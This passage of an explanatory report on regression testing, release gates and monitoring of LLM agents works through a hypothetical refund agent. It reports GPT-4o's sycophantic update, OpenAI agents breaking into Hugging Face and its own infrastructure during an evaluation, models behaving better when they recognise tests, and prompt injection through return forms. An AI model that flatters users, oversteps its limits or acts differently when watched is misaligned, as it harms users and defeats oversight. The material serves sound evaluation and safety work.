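| Retrieval index (the searchable store of documents that feeds the prompt) | A rebuilt index returns last year's refund policy | Retailer's content staff |
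| Adapter (a small set of extra weights trained on top of a fixed model) | Training on gift returns makes the agent worse at damage disputes | Retailer's machine-learning team |
| Tool description | A reworded description leads the model to pick store credit over a card refund | Payment provider |
| Serving hardware | Requests move to machines with slightly different arithmetic | Supplier |

If the retailer keeps its prompts in the same repository as its code, editing a prompt can trigger the tests. Changes made by the supplier don't trigger them, so the retailer also has to run the suite on a schedule. A change at one stage of the system can also affect the results of another. *A practical blueprint for evaluating conversational AI at scale* (Kulkarni, Bhatawdekar and Garcia, 2025) reports that at Dropbox a small adjustment to retrieval, ranking or filtering could turn a correct answer into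 an invented one.

### From a changed output to a changed rate

Suppose the agent has a 95% chance of passing each of 100 test cases. It will pass all 100 in only about 0.6% of test runs, so a rule that blocks a release after any failure would block nearly every release. If the retailer runs the suite twice without changing anything, nine or ten cases will typically get a different verdict the second time. Flaky tests are a milder form of this problem in conventional software. Research cited in *AgentAssay* attributes 2 to 16% of test failures in large software projects to them. Programmers try to repair flaky tests as defects, but an agent's variability is part of how it works.

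*AgentAssay* therefore replaces the classical definition of a regression, f′(x) ≠ f(x), with

p_new < p_base − δ,

where p_base and p_new are the success rates of the old and new versions and δ is the largest fall that the developer will tolerate. If there are too few runs to tell, the verdict is "inconclusive". The old definition still suits the deterministic parts. If the payment tool lets through $200.01 without approval even once, something has broken, whatever the average.

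To detect a fall from p₁ to p₂ with separate cases for each version, the usual approximation for the number of cases per version is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, meaning that the test reports a difference between two equally good versions one time in 20. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so the test catches a real fall of this size four times in five. For a fall from 95% to 92%,

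n ≈ 7.85 · (0.0475 + 0.0736) / 0.0009 ≈ 1,056.

A retailer with 200 cases per version would detect this drop only about 23% of the time, so its agent could get worse and still pass after every change. Testing only for a drop, rather than for a change in either direction, reduces the number of cases needed to about 830 per version.

Large drops can be detected with far fewer test cases. About 140 cases per version are enough to detect a drop from 95% to 85%, and fewer than 50 are enough for a drop to 75%. This fits the advice in Anthropic's guide to evaluating agents that a new project can start with 20 to 50 tasks, because early changes tend to have large effects. For a mature product, 20 to 50 tasks will catch only severe regressions.

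### What pairing saves

The retailer can reduce the number of cases by giving both versions the same ones. Some requests are hard for any version, and with separate samples, one version may happen to get more of them. Pairing removes this source of noise. The formula becomes

N = 7.85 · [p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ − 2ρ√(p₁q₁p₂q₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where q is 1 − p and ρ is the correlation between the two versions' results on the same case. With ρ at 0.5, the fall from 95% to 92% takes about 540 shared cases, or 1,080 runs in total instead of 2,112.

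McNemar's test, the standard test for such pairs, uses only the cases on which the versions disagree, because the others give no evidence about which version is better. Of the 540 cases, one would expect about 25 that only the old version passes and 9 that only the new one passes. If the versions were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur less than 1% of the time.

*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) applied this method to 40 model comparisons on a public leaderboard. Pairing reduced the required number of questions by a median factor of 2.15. Even so, 11 of the 40 comparisons had too few questions to detect, with 80% power, a gap of the size shown.

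Pairing may help less when testing an agent than it did with those models, which answered fixed questions. It helps only to the extent that the same cases keep failing. If every case had the same 95% chance of success on every run, ρ would be 0 and pairing would not help. The retailer can roughly estimate ρ by running the unchanged agent twice on the same suite.

The cases also have to be independent of one another. When Kotawala accounted for questions being grouped by subject on another benchmark, the number of unresolved comparisons between neighbouring models rose from four to six out of nine.

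### Cost, false alarms and drifting judges

*AgentAssay* gives the example of a regression check that runs 50 scenarios 100 times each, which would cost $25,000 to $75,000 for a complex agent at $5 to $15 per run. Simpler agents cost much less, and the 7,605 runs in the paper's experiments cost $227, about three cents each. A sequential test, which checks results as they arrive and stops once the evidence is clear enough, reduced the number of runs in those experiments by 78%.

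The paper also compares "fingerprints" of runs, which summarise features such as tool use and output structure. In a setting where pass-or-fail results detected no changes, fingerprints detected them 86% of the time. But a changed fingerprint shows only that the agent behaves differently, so someone still has to decide whether the difference matters. For example, if the refund agent starts looking up the policy before the order, its fingerprint changes even though no customer is worse off.

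Frequent testing produces false alarms. At the 5% significance level, independent tests of 20 harmless changes have a 64% chance of producing at least one. *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*, by two Google engineers (Mullen and Gunderman, 2026), advises against blocking a code change on a single noisy evaluation and recommends tracking pass rates over larger batches. Developers who do this should also compare each version with a fixed older one. Ten changes that each lower the pass rate by half a percentage point could all pass a comparison with the previous version, but together they would lower it by five points.

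The evaluation itself may also vary between runs. Saberidokht's *From weeks to a day* reports that at Airbnb, the same model judge's scores drifted by about 1% between runs on the same data, while the real differences engineers were trying to detect were 1 to 3%. About three-quarters of the model-written reference answers changed when the model wrote them again. Airbnb now stores each reference answer and judge score and reuses them whenever the inputs are identical. This removes a lot of noise and saves money because more than half of the outputs from competing versions were identical. It doesn't make the judge more accurate, and wrong scores are reused along with correct ones, so people still need to check the scores occasionally.

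### Is the testing pipeline missing?

Ma and colleagues argued in August 2025 that LLM applications lack a testing pipeline for their whole lifecycle. They objected that most research stops at deployment, and they found no mechanisms built into CI for comparing versions, detecting differences in behaviour and checking whether meaning had been preserved. Failures in real use were not added to test sets, which soon became obsolete. As a result, they said, developers often notice lost capabilities only weeks or months after deployment.

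By 2026, each of these pieces existed somewhere. *AgentAssay* describes statistical release checks for CI, and an earlier tool, agentrial, ran agents repeatedly, tested for regressions and connected to CI. Airbnb runs a small set of inputs, including cases from past incidents, through its whole production path for every release candidate. It also trains small adapters, each in under an hour, to fix single bugs, and checks that none causes a regression in areas that experts have reviewed. Chrome for Developers' *Your mental model for AI testing*, a guide for web programmers, recommends running regression tests after a prompt or model change and regularly adding difficult inputs from production.

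So the claim that such mechanisms are lacking is out of date, but the existence of guides and tools doesn't show how many teams use them or how well they work. Ge, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents*, reviewed 355 papers and found that testing had the largest share of contributions, but evidence from sustained operation was limited. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* still finds no comprehensive framework for managing variability across prompts, models, tools, memory and environments.

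Better evidence on how well regression tests work comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, which have both published accounts of regressions they released despite extensive pre-release testing.

### OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive acts. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

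According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several adjustments, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each adjustment had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

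The offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and launched the update based on the positive results.

An A/B test that counts approval will favour a model that has learned to seek approval. A larger sample only makes that result more certain, so more test cases would not have helped. Spotify's *Better Experiments with LLM Evals* recommends checking offline scores against outcomes with real users. This is usually sound advice, but here the two kinds of evidence agreed and neither revealed the problem. OpenAI's published specification for its models already discouraged sycophancy, but the company had no test for it.

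OpenAI monitored early usage and feedback for two days after the release and concluded by Sunday 27 April that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Afterwards it started adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process. It also promised to treat issues such as deception, reliability and personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the only evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good. It said it would also try an early-testing phase with volunteers.

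### Anthropic's three infrastructure faults

In August and September 2025, Claude's replies got worse for some users although nobody had retrained the model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the decline to three faults in the systems that serve Claude.

The first began on 5 August, when some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers configured for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of that model's requests at first, and 16% in the worst hour after a routine change in load balancing on 29 August. The second began on 25 August with a wrong setting on one type of chip. It occasionally made very unlikely words probable, so a user who asked in English might see Thai characters in the reply. The third came from a rewrite of the code that picks each next word. Engineers had removed an old workaround because they thought they had fixed the underlying problem, and this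 exposed a compiler bug that sometimes discarded the most probable word, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

Before such changes, Anthropic normally ran benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance checks, tried the system by hand and released to a small group first. The evaluations missed the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Users had been reporting problems since early August, but their reports looked like the usual variation in feedback. When reports spiked on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with the load-balancing change. Privacy controls also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong.

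The first fault was hard to detect from an average success rate. Suppose Claude succeeds on 95% of correctly routed requests and on none of the misrouted ones. With 0.8% misrouted, the overall rate falls only to 94.2%, and detecting that drop takes about 14,000 cases per version. With 16% misrouted, it falls to about 80%, and 70 cases are enough. The actual replies to misrouted requests were worse but not useless, so detection would have been harder still. The average also hid that some users had much worse service than others, because once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up requests were likely to go there too. Comparing results server by server would have needed far fewer cases, provided that the tests ran on the production servers.

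Anthropic began investigating in late August after persistent complaints, and engineers fixed or reversed the faults during September, although one cloud platform had not yet received its fix when the postmortem appeared. The company developed evaluations that better distinguish working from broken implementations and committed to running quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. It also added a check for unexpected characters and replaced the approximate word-selection method with an exact but slightly less efficient one.

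OpenAI carried out a similar investigation of its coding agent Codex a month later. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports no single large cause behind users' complaints. The team reran evaluations on each type of hardware, on successive versions of the software and on two months of prompt changes. The prompt changes had caused no regression, but some older machines performed slightly worse, and OpenAI removed them. Performance also fell each time the agent summarised a long conversation to save space.

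### Claude Code in 2026

A closer parallel to the retailer's situation came in spring 2026, when users complained about Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* identifies three changes, all to the software around the model.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort to make replies faster. Its tests had detected a slight drop in performance, but the company wrongly expected users to prefer the faster replies, and it reversed the change on 7 April. On 26 March, it released an update meant to delete old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug deleted it again on every later turn, which made the agent forgetful and repetitive. The bug passed code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, so tests that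 used only new conversations could not detect it.

The last change was a prompt instruction that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final replies to 100 words unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing showed no regression. After complaints, engineers removed lines of the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop. If that means three percentage points, as in the fall from 95% to 92%, a suite would need several hundred paired cases to detect it reliably, and they would have to be cases where brevity makes the results worse.

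InfoQ (2026) describes an audit by one user, Stella Laurenzo, of 6,852 Claude Code session files with 234,760 tool calls. She found that the agent had shifted from researching before it edited code to editing first. Anthropic's account does not confirm all her findings, but the reported symptoms match it closely. A developer could monitor trajectories for such a shift without first judging whether each piece of work was correct.

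Anthropic now says it will run a broad suite of tests for each model after every change to Claude Code's system prompt, test the effect of individual lines, and have more of its staff use the same build as the public. It also plans to trial changes that might reduce the model's intelligence for longer and release them gradually.

### Suites for new abilities and suites for old ones

Anthropic's guide to evaluating agents distinguishes capability evaluations from regression evaluations. Capability evaluations contain tasks that the agent often fails, so that developers can see improvement, while regression evaluations contain tasks that it should pass nearly every time. "Capability" here does not refer to dangerous capabilities. Once the agent has mastered a capability task, developers can move it to the regression suite, which the guide calls "graduating" the task.

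The high pass rate also makes regressions easier to detect. When each version is tested on a separate sample, detecting a fall from 99.5% to 96.5% takes about 340 cases per version, while detecting a fall from 50% to 47% takes about 4,350. A developer who watches only a difficult benchmark is therefore more likely to miss small losses.

However, a task can graduate by luck. An agent that succeeds on a task 80% of the time has a 33% chance of passing it five times in a row. If five straight passes are enough to graduate, some such tasks will enter the suite, and its pass rate will later fall even though the agent has not changed. The retailer should measure the baseline again after choosing the tasks.

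A regression suite also needs both cases where the system should act and cases where it should not. Anthropic learned this from web search, where testing only the cases in which Claude should search could have produced a model that searched for almost everything. Similarly, if the retailer adds tests only for forbidden refunds, a version that refuses every refund will pass them.

### Safety evaluations after small updates

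OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update is unusually specific about which safety tests it repeated at the time. The evaluations that could block an ordinary update mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, and OpenAI also tested answers on subjects such as suicide and health. It used evaluations of hallucination and deception more to track progress than to block a release. It tested for severe risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, only on potentially frontier models, and red-teamed only those models and risky new products. A personality update could therefore pass every safety test that applied to it and still cause a safety problem.

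There is a reasonable case for not repeating every safety evaluation after every change. A new line in the refund agent's prompt is unlikely to add to the model's knowledge of virology, and expert red teaming is too expensive to repeat for every change of wording. The case is much weaker for tests of the model's tendencies and resistance to attack, because both can change when only the harness changes. Anthropic's new rule for Claude Code's prompts is about quality, and the company doesn't say which safety evaluations the broad suite includes.

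The retailer could repeat its tests of hidden instructions, false stories and requests for other customers' addresses after every change to the prompt, tools or model. It could run dangerous-capability tests only when the model's weights change, when its tools are greatly extended, or when law or company policy requires them. The first set of tests is cheaper to run but still needs many attempts. Detecting a rise in the attack success rate from 1% to 2% takes about 2,300 attempts per version with separate samples, so a suite of 100 stored attacks would probably miss it.

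## Release decisions and monitoring in use

The retailer has retested a new version of the refund agent, and somebody must now decide whether to release it to customers. Engineers call this decision a release gate if test results determine it. Software teams usually expect to keep testing after the release and to undo it if something goes wrong, while safety evaluators worry more about releases that nobody can undo.

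### Staged rollouts and safety gates

Many software teams release small changes often. Each new version first handles a small share of the traffic, perhaps 5%, and the old version handles the rest. If nothing unusual happens, the team raises the share in steps. If errors increase, the team rolls back, sending all traffic to the old version again.

Agents make this harder because a job may still be running when a new version is released. Ge and colleagues describe how Anthropic updated Claude Research, a system in which a lead agent assigns searches to other agents. An update could reach agents mid-task, so the team ran the old and new versions side by side and moved traffic over gradually. The refund agent would need the same gradual rollout if it waits days for a returned parcel before paying.

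Suppose the retailer handles 10,000 conversations a day, and the new version reveals another customer's address in 1% of them. If staff notice after three days, a full release has leaked 300 addresses, while a rollout to 5% of conversations has leaked 15. Limiting the errors to 15 would be a good result if they were small overpayments, but rolling back the release does not undo the disclosure of an address. A rarer leak would probably go unnoticed at the 5% stage. If one conversation in 10,000 leaked an address, there would be about a 70% chance of no leaks during a week at 5% of traffic.

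Some releases cannot be rolled back. Once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can keep a copy. And if a model gives a group the missing step for a biological weapon, the group will still have that knowledge even if the company withdraws the model the next day.

Developers' safety frameworks, the policies that set out how they manage severe risks, call for evaluation before release. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, a model that reaches "High" capability needs safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches "Critical" capability needs them during development, according to The Decoder. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation to the company's leadership.

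Safety concerns can delay releases. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Anthropic wanted time to develop new protections, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, may extend the delay if progress by January is unsatisfactory. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes a pause on general release. Such a pause does not by itself limit a company's internal use of a model.

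A model can do harm before anyone releases it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal evaluation. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the agents ran with reduced safeguards so that evaluators could test cyber risks fully, and they also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. A check at public release would have come too late to prevent this.

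*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that nobody was monitoring the model that broke out, because OpenAI had underestimated what it could do. This arrangement is circular, because the company decided how closely to watch the model based on an estimate of its abilities, which the evaluation was supposed to provide.

OpenAI has since added checks earlier in development. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards good results, on its latest models intended for deployment. The company also delayed its largest planned run until smaller ones had given more evidence of aligned behaviour. In September, Astra became the first model it designated as Critical for cybersecurity, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*.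 By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* listed separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also covers a review before internal deployment.

### What companies and the EU require

The EU's rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). Providers may follow the Code of Practice or show compliance in another way. The Code's safety chapter, published by the European Commission, covers only models with systemic risk and treats evaluation as part of a model's entire lifecycle. Company frameworks overlap with this chapter. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet EU and Californian law, while Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*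 (2026) is voluntary. On 2 December, Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 of its policy, effective from 8 July, as current.

According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, the Code requires evaluations before release that reduce the chance of a model deceiving its evaluators and that match the model's expected use. OpenAI first runs a set of scalable evaluations with preset performance levels. Some of these evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a new risk tier, but a high score does not prove that it has, so the company also considers expert red teaming and outside evaluations. If the remaining risk is too high, OpenAI does not deploy the model without further safeguards. If the risk is acceptable, it records its reasons and the foreseeable conditions under which they might no longer hold.

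Anthropic's release policy has become more flexible. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that the original policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place in time. The February 2026 rewrite separated the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot promise to follow alone. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful determine how fast the field moves. The company may still pause, but it commits to delay only in certain scenarios, such as when it has a clear lead with a highly capable model. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer ultimately decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on competitors' models posing similar risks, the board and an oversight trust must also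 approve it.

Both companies also state when they will look at the risks again:

| Company | Trigger | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Every 3 to 6 months | Publish a Risk Report on all publicly deployed models and the riskiest internal ones |
| Anthropic | It publicly deploys a model that it judges significantly more capable than all those whose risks it has publicly analysed | Publish an analysis of that model's risks |
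| Anthropic | It determines that an internal model could pose risks from high-stakes misalignment or automated research that significantly exceed those of all models it has publicly analysed | Publish an analysis within 30 days |
| OpenAI | It has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its basis for accepting a model's systemic risks | Complete a risk assessment, then update the Model Report as appropriate |
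| OpenAI | Every six months, for its most capable models | Decide whether to update the Model Report |
| OpenAI | It releases an updated model, or has reason to believe that a model's risk profile has materially changed | Possibly run a lighter evaluation |

The risks that count in the second row are chemical or biological weapons production, high-stakes misalignment and automated research. High-stakes misalignment means, roughly, that a widely trusted AI system could sabotage important work. OpenAI records its risk assessment in its Model Report. The update duties in the table apply to models subject to the EU's AI Act. OpenAI's examples of an undermined basis are further training that materially changes a model's capabilities, new uses or integrations that materially increase risk, and a serious incident. At the six-month check, OpenAI considers an update unnecessary if capabilities have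 not materially changed since the last update, if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the Code.

Words such as "significantly" and "materially" leave much to the company's judgement, but fixed numbers have also caused problems. Anthropic (2026) reports that, under the first version of its policy, it once finished its evaluations three days after a three-month deadline. It says the extra days improved the tests, and it lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. It also found that its methods did not let it confidently predict the safety margin that the policy had specified for models trained with six times more resources.

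Under the current wording, Anthropic compares a new model with those whose risks it has already analysed in public. One advantage over comparing each model only with the one before is that several small improvements without an analysis can together count as a significant improvement.

After release, the Code requires providers to track serious incidents. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), they must report an incident within 2 to 15 days, depending on its severity, send updates every four weeks until they resolve it, and submit a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The reports must cover the chain of events, the model's role in it and the root cause. OpenAI believes that monitoring after deployment is better suited to many risks of harmful manipulation, such as influence operations, than model evaluations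 before deployment.

### Three companies and one refund agent

None of these triggers would lead anyone to retest the refund agent after a model update made its refunds more generous, because they cover severe harms from models rather than problems in a system like the retailer's. Suppose the retailer buys its agent from a software company, which rents the model from an AI developer. Xia and Zhu distinguish six roles in such a supply chain, and the table applies them to this case.

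| Role | In this case | What it is well placed to test or notice |
|---|---|---|
| Producer | AI developer that makes the model | Dangerous capabilities, tendencies and resistance to common jailbreaks |
| Provider | Software company that builds the agent | Harness code, prompts, tool calls and instructions hidden in return forms |
| Partner | Outside auditor or system integrator | Whether the other companies' test results hold up |
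| Deployer | Retailer | Refund rules, order data, the real mix of requests and handover to employees |
| User | Customer in the chat | A wrong or confusing answer |
| Affected entity | Person whose address the agent reveals | The harm itself, perhaps without ever having used the agent |

The difficult cases are those that no single row covers. The agent could still pay out a $900 refund in five parts if the software company thinks the retailer sets the spending limit and the retailer thinks the product enforces it, even though each has tested its own part correctly. To avoid this, they could name one company to test each rule on the whole system, using the retailer's real settings.

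The information needed for testing is also divided between the AI developer and the retailer. The retailer sees complaints but may not know that the model has changed, and the developer may not see the complaints. The Code partly addresses this by requiring providers of the most capable models to give downstream developers, users and third parties a clear way to report incidents. The retailer also needs notice of model and prompt changes, and time to run its regression suite before they take effect, preferably guaranteed by contract.

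The retailer has less research to draw on than the developer. *Test & Evaluation Best Practices for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (Chandrasekaran, Cody and colleagues, 2023) divides testing into three stages: the model as a component, the integrated system, and the system after deployment. It reports a lot of research on the model but limited work on the other two stages. Ge and colleagues found limited evidence from sustained operation, which suggests that research on the last stage was still weak in 2026.

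### Why a pass may not last

The people who use a system differ from those who tested it, and they learn how to get what they want from it. Before release, a tester may try 200 stories on the refund agent. After release, thousands of customers try their own, and someone posts a story that got them a refund. The mix of requests then changes because of how the agent behaves, so even a test set drawn from last month's real chats is out of date.

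Even if suppliers change nothing, an agent with memory can change without a release, because the cases it stores affect its later decisions. Suppose the refund agent stores a summary of each case and looks up similar ones before it decides. One mistaken refund after 45 days becomes a precedent for granting the next late request, and that refund becomes another precedent. Tests that start with an empty memory still pass. The retailer could test with a copy of the live system's memory, or start some tests with memory built up over several months.

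A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) measured this recognition with 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use. They scored each model by the chance that it rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use, so guessing scores 0.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, below the human baseline of 0.92. Models recognised tests of agents better than chat tests.

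The model that Williams and colleagues tested in 2026 recognised almost every conventional evaluation. But the two studies used different materials and measures, so the difference between their results does not measure progress.

Both experiments asked a model to sort records. A model that can do this when asked may not do it unprompted while handling a refund, and recognising a test distorts the result only if it changes the model's behaviour. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) found causal evidence that models take fewer covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, when they are aware of being evaluated. After training against covert actions, their rate in OpenAI's o3 fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned being evaluated, and the researchers could not rule out that this awareness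 accounted for part of the improvement.

A simple calculation shows how large the distortion could be. Let a be the violation rate when the model thinks it is in a test, b the rate when it does not, and r the share of cases that it takes for tests. Then

observed rate = r · a + (1 − r) · b.

Suppose a is 0.1% and b is 2%, values invented for illustration. With r at 98.9%, as in Williams and colleagues' conventional evaluations, testers would measure a violation rate of 0.12%. With r at 5%, as in their real conversations, the rate in use would be 1.9%, about 16 times higher. If a and b were equal, the two rates would be the same however well the model recognised tests. Measuring a and b for a particular model is difficult.

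One response is to make tests more realistic, as Williams and colleagues did with their simulated conversations. Evaluators can also report results separately for runs in which the model mentioned a test and runs in which it did not, although a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* acknowledges as a limitation that models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists the ability to recognise an evaluation when prompted as an example of its lowest tier for loss of control, so the company does not regard that ability alone as a sign of high risk.

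### Monitoring as testing

Monitoring means observing a system while people use it. It resembles testing, except that customers choose the inputs and nobody has written down the right answers. The retailer therefore cannot compare outputs with a reference answer, but it can still use rule checks, final-state checks and model judges. It must also decide which conversations to examine, because people cannot read them all.

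If 10 of the day's 10,000 conversations contain a forbidden refund, an employee who reads 18 at random has less than a 2% chance of finding even one violation. A monitor that costs little to run could first screen all the conversations. If it flags 90% of violations and 2% of clean conversations, it passes on 9 violations and about 200 false alarms to a stronger model, which keeps 8 violations and 10 false alarms. The employee still reads 18 conversations, but almost half contain a violation.

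In 2024, Anthropic described a similar plan for protecting its models against misuse. Fast classifiers would filter requests and replies in real time. In slower monitoring, a small model would scan the content and a larger one would examine anything suspicious. Unclear cases could go to human reviewers. Because replies do not wait for the slower checks, those checks cannot prevent the first harmful reply. If the refund agent's monitor runs overnight, it can flag a bad refund only after the money has gone, so the retailer still needs the spending limit in the payment tool.

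Filtering conversations this way hides the violations the monitor misses. In the example, the monitor misses about one violation in every 9,800 unflagged conversations. An employee who reads 50 of those at random every day would find about two violations in a year. A faster check is to plant staged violations and count how many the monitor flags, as mutation testing does with faults in code. This gives a useful catch rate only if the staged violations are as hard to detect as real ones.

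The retailer can also set alarms on totals instead of single conversations. If the agent decides 2,400 refund requests a day and normally approves 60%, chance alone moves the daily approval rate by about one percentage point. An alarm that goes off when the rate is below 57% or above 63% would do so by chance about once a year. With 50 such measures, the retailer would get a false alarm about once a week. Real demand varies more than this calculation assumes, so the retailer should set the limits from past data. An alarm on the approval rate would not detect an agent that starts refusing honest customers and paying dishonest ones in equal numbers.

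OpenAI now monitors its most capable models' internal work in stages. Classifiers check the model's internal activity at every word or word fragment it produces, and pass concerns to automated investigators that review the tool calls, the available reasoning and the whole sequence of actions. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system raises a concern. If an alert points to a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power the work needs.

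The pause rule puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, which is sensible when harm may be irreversible. But the two half-hours together allow an agent up to an hour of further activity. Stopping the model takes much less time. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, OpenAI can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. Training also takes place without internet access, and work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. An automatic stop avoids the wait for a human decision, but it needs a rule that a program can check.

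In October 2026, METR reported gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents, and OpenAI has since widened that monitoring. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would independently evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring.

### From an incident to a test case

Before the retailer can turn an incident into a test, it has to find out what happened. Users of Claude Research complained that it missed information that was easy to find, but the developers could not tell whether the cause was poor search queries, bad choices of sources or faulty tools. They could locate the failures only after they began recording in detail what the system did in production.

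For a wrongly paid refund, the record should include the conversation, the order data and the agent's memory as they were at the time, the tools' outputs, and the versions of the model and prompt. The retailer removes personal details, writes an oracle that detects the mistake, and runs the case on the version that failed. If the agent makes the mistake in only 5% of runs, it takes about 60 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it again. A test that runs the case only once after each change would usually pass even if the fault remained.

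The retailer should also test variants of the case. If a customer got paid by claiming to have been in hospital, a fix that blocks the word "hospital" passes the original test but fails when a customer mentions surgery instead. Testing the fix on variants its developers haven't seen shows whether it generalises. The suite should also include honest customers with similar stories, whom the agent should send to an employee rather than accuse of fraud.

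Anthropic's 2024 plan applies the same cycle to jailbreaks. When monitoring or an outside researcher finds a new one, the company retrains its classifiers and tests them against the new pattern. It has also tried to find jailbreaks before attackers do. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describe an automated red-teaming system for this purpose. Between April and September 2026, the company tested the system on its biological-weapons classifiers and compared the results with those of its bug bounties, which pay outsiders for successful attacks. The goal was for the system to find at least as much as all the bounty hunters combined, and in October Anthropic declared the goal met. Unlike a bug bounty, which depends on when people choose to take part, such a system can rerun its attacks after every change to the classifiers.

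## Proposals for combining the two kinds of testing

When the retailer turns a wrongly paid refund into a test, it records the run and repeats it after each change, as software engineers do, and tries new versions of the customer's story, as red teamers do. Several researchers have proposed more systematic ways to combine the two fields' methods. Ma and colleagues offer four strategies and a message language for agents. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* proposes that testers write assertions about trajectories. In *Position*, Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026) argue that testers should vary an agent's environment and observe how its behaviour changes.

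### Four strategies

Ma and colleagues call their strategies retain, translate, integrate and runtime.

Retaining a method means continuing to use it where it already works. The refund agent's payment tool is ordinary code, so the retailer can keep its load tests and its unit tests of the $200 limit. The strategy also applies to safety methods. For security problems, Ma and colleagues keep the AI community's attacks as the main method and add ordinary infrastructure tests, such as checking whether someone can call the payment tool without permission.

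Translating a method means keeping its purpose but changing how the output is judged. For the agent's refusal messages, a judge model with a rubric replaces an exact comparison.

An integrated test combines methods from both fields. For the 30-day rule, boundary value analysis supplies two requests, one made after 30 days and one after 31. Red teaming supplies three additions: a hospital stay, an invented promise from an employee, and an instruction hidden in the return form. Testing each request alone and with each addition gives eight cases. The agent may pay in the four 30-day cases but not in the four 31-day cases. A boundary test without the additions would miss an agent that breaks the rule out of sympathy, and a red team that tried only very late requests might miss one that pays when the customer is one day late.

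The runtime strategy continues testing after deployment because some faults appear only in production. Ordinary monitoring can record which stored cases the refund agent reads in each conversation. A semantic check can then search the reply for another customer's details, even if the agent has reworded them.

Ma and colleagues match six kinds of challenge to these strategies:

| Challenge | Strategy |
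|---|---|
| Judging meaning and consistent behaviour | Translate |
| Test data for an unlimited range of inputs | Integrate |
| Changing state that is hard to observe | Runtime |
| Outdated knowledge and regressions | Translate |
| Security and ethical compliance | Retain |
| Images, speech and whole-system integration | Integrate |

The mapping is looser than the table shows. Ma and colleagues use whole-system performance, which belongs in the last row, as an example of retaining a method, and they recommend both integration and translation for judging meaning. The strategies are useful terms for describing combinations, but the retailer can't use them to determine which combination will find more failures. Integration is also the most demanding strategy. A company can retain its existing tests without consulting anyone in the other field, but the eight refund cases need someone who knows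 the policy's limits and someone who knows how people persuade agents to exceed them.

### A message language built for testing

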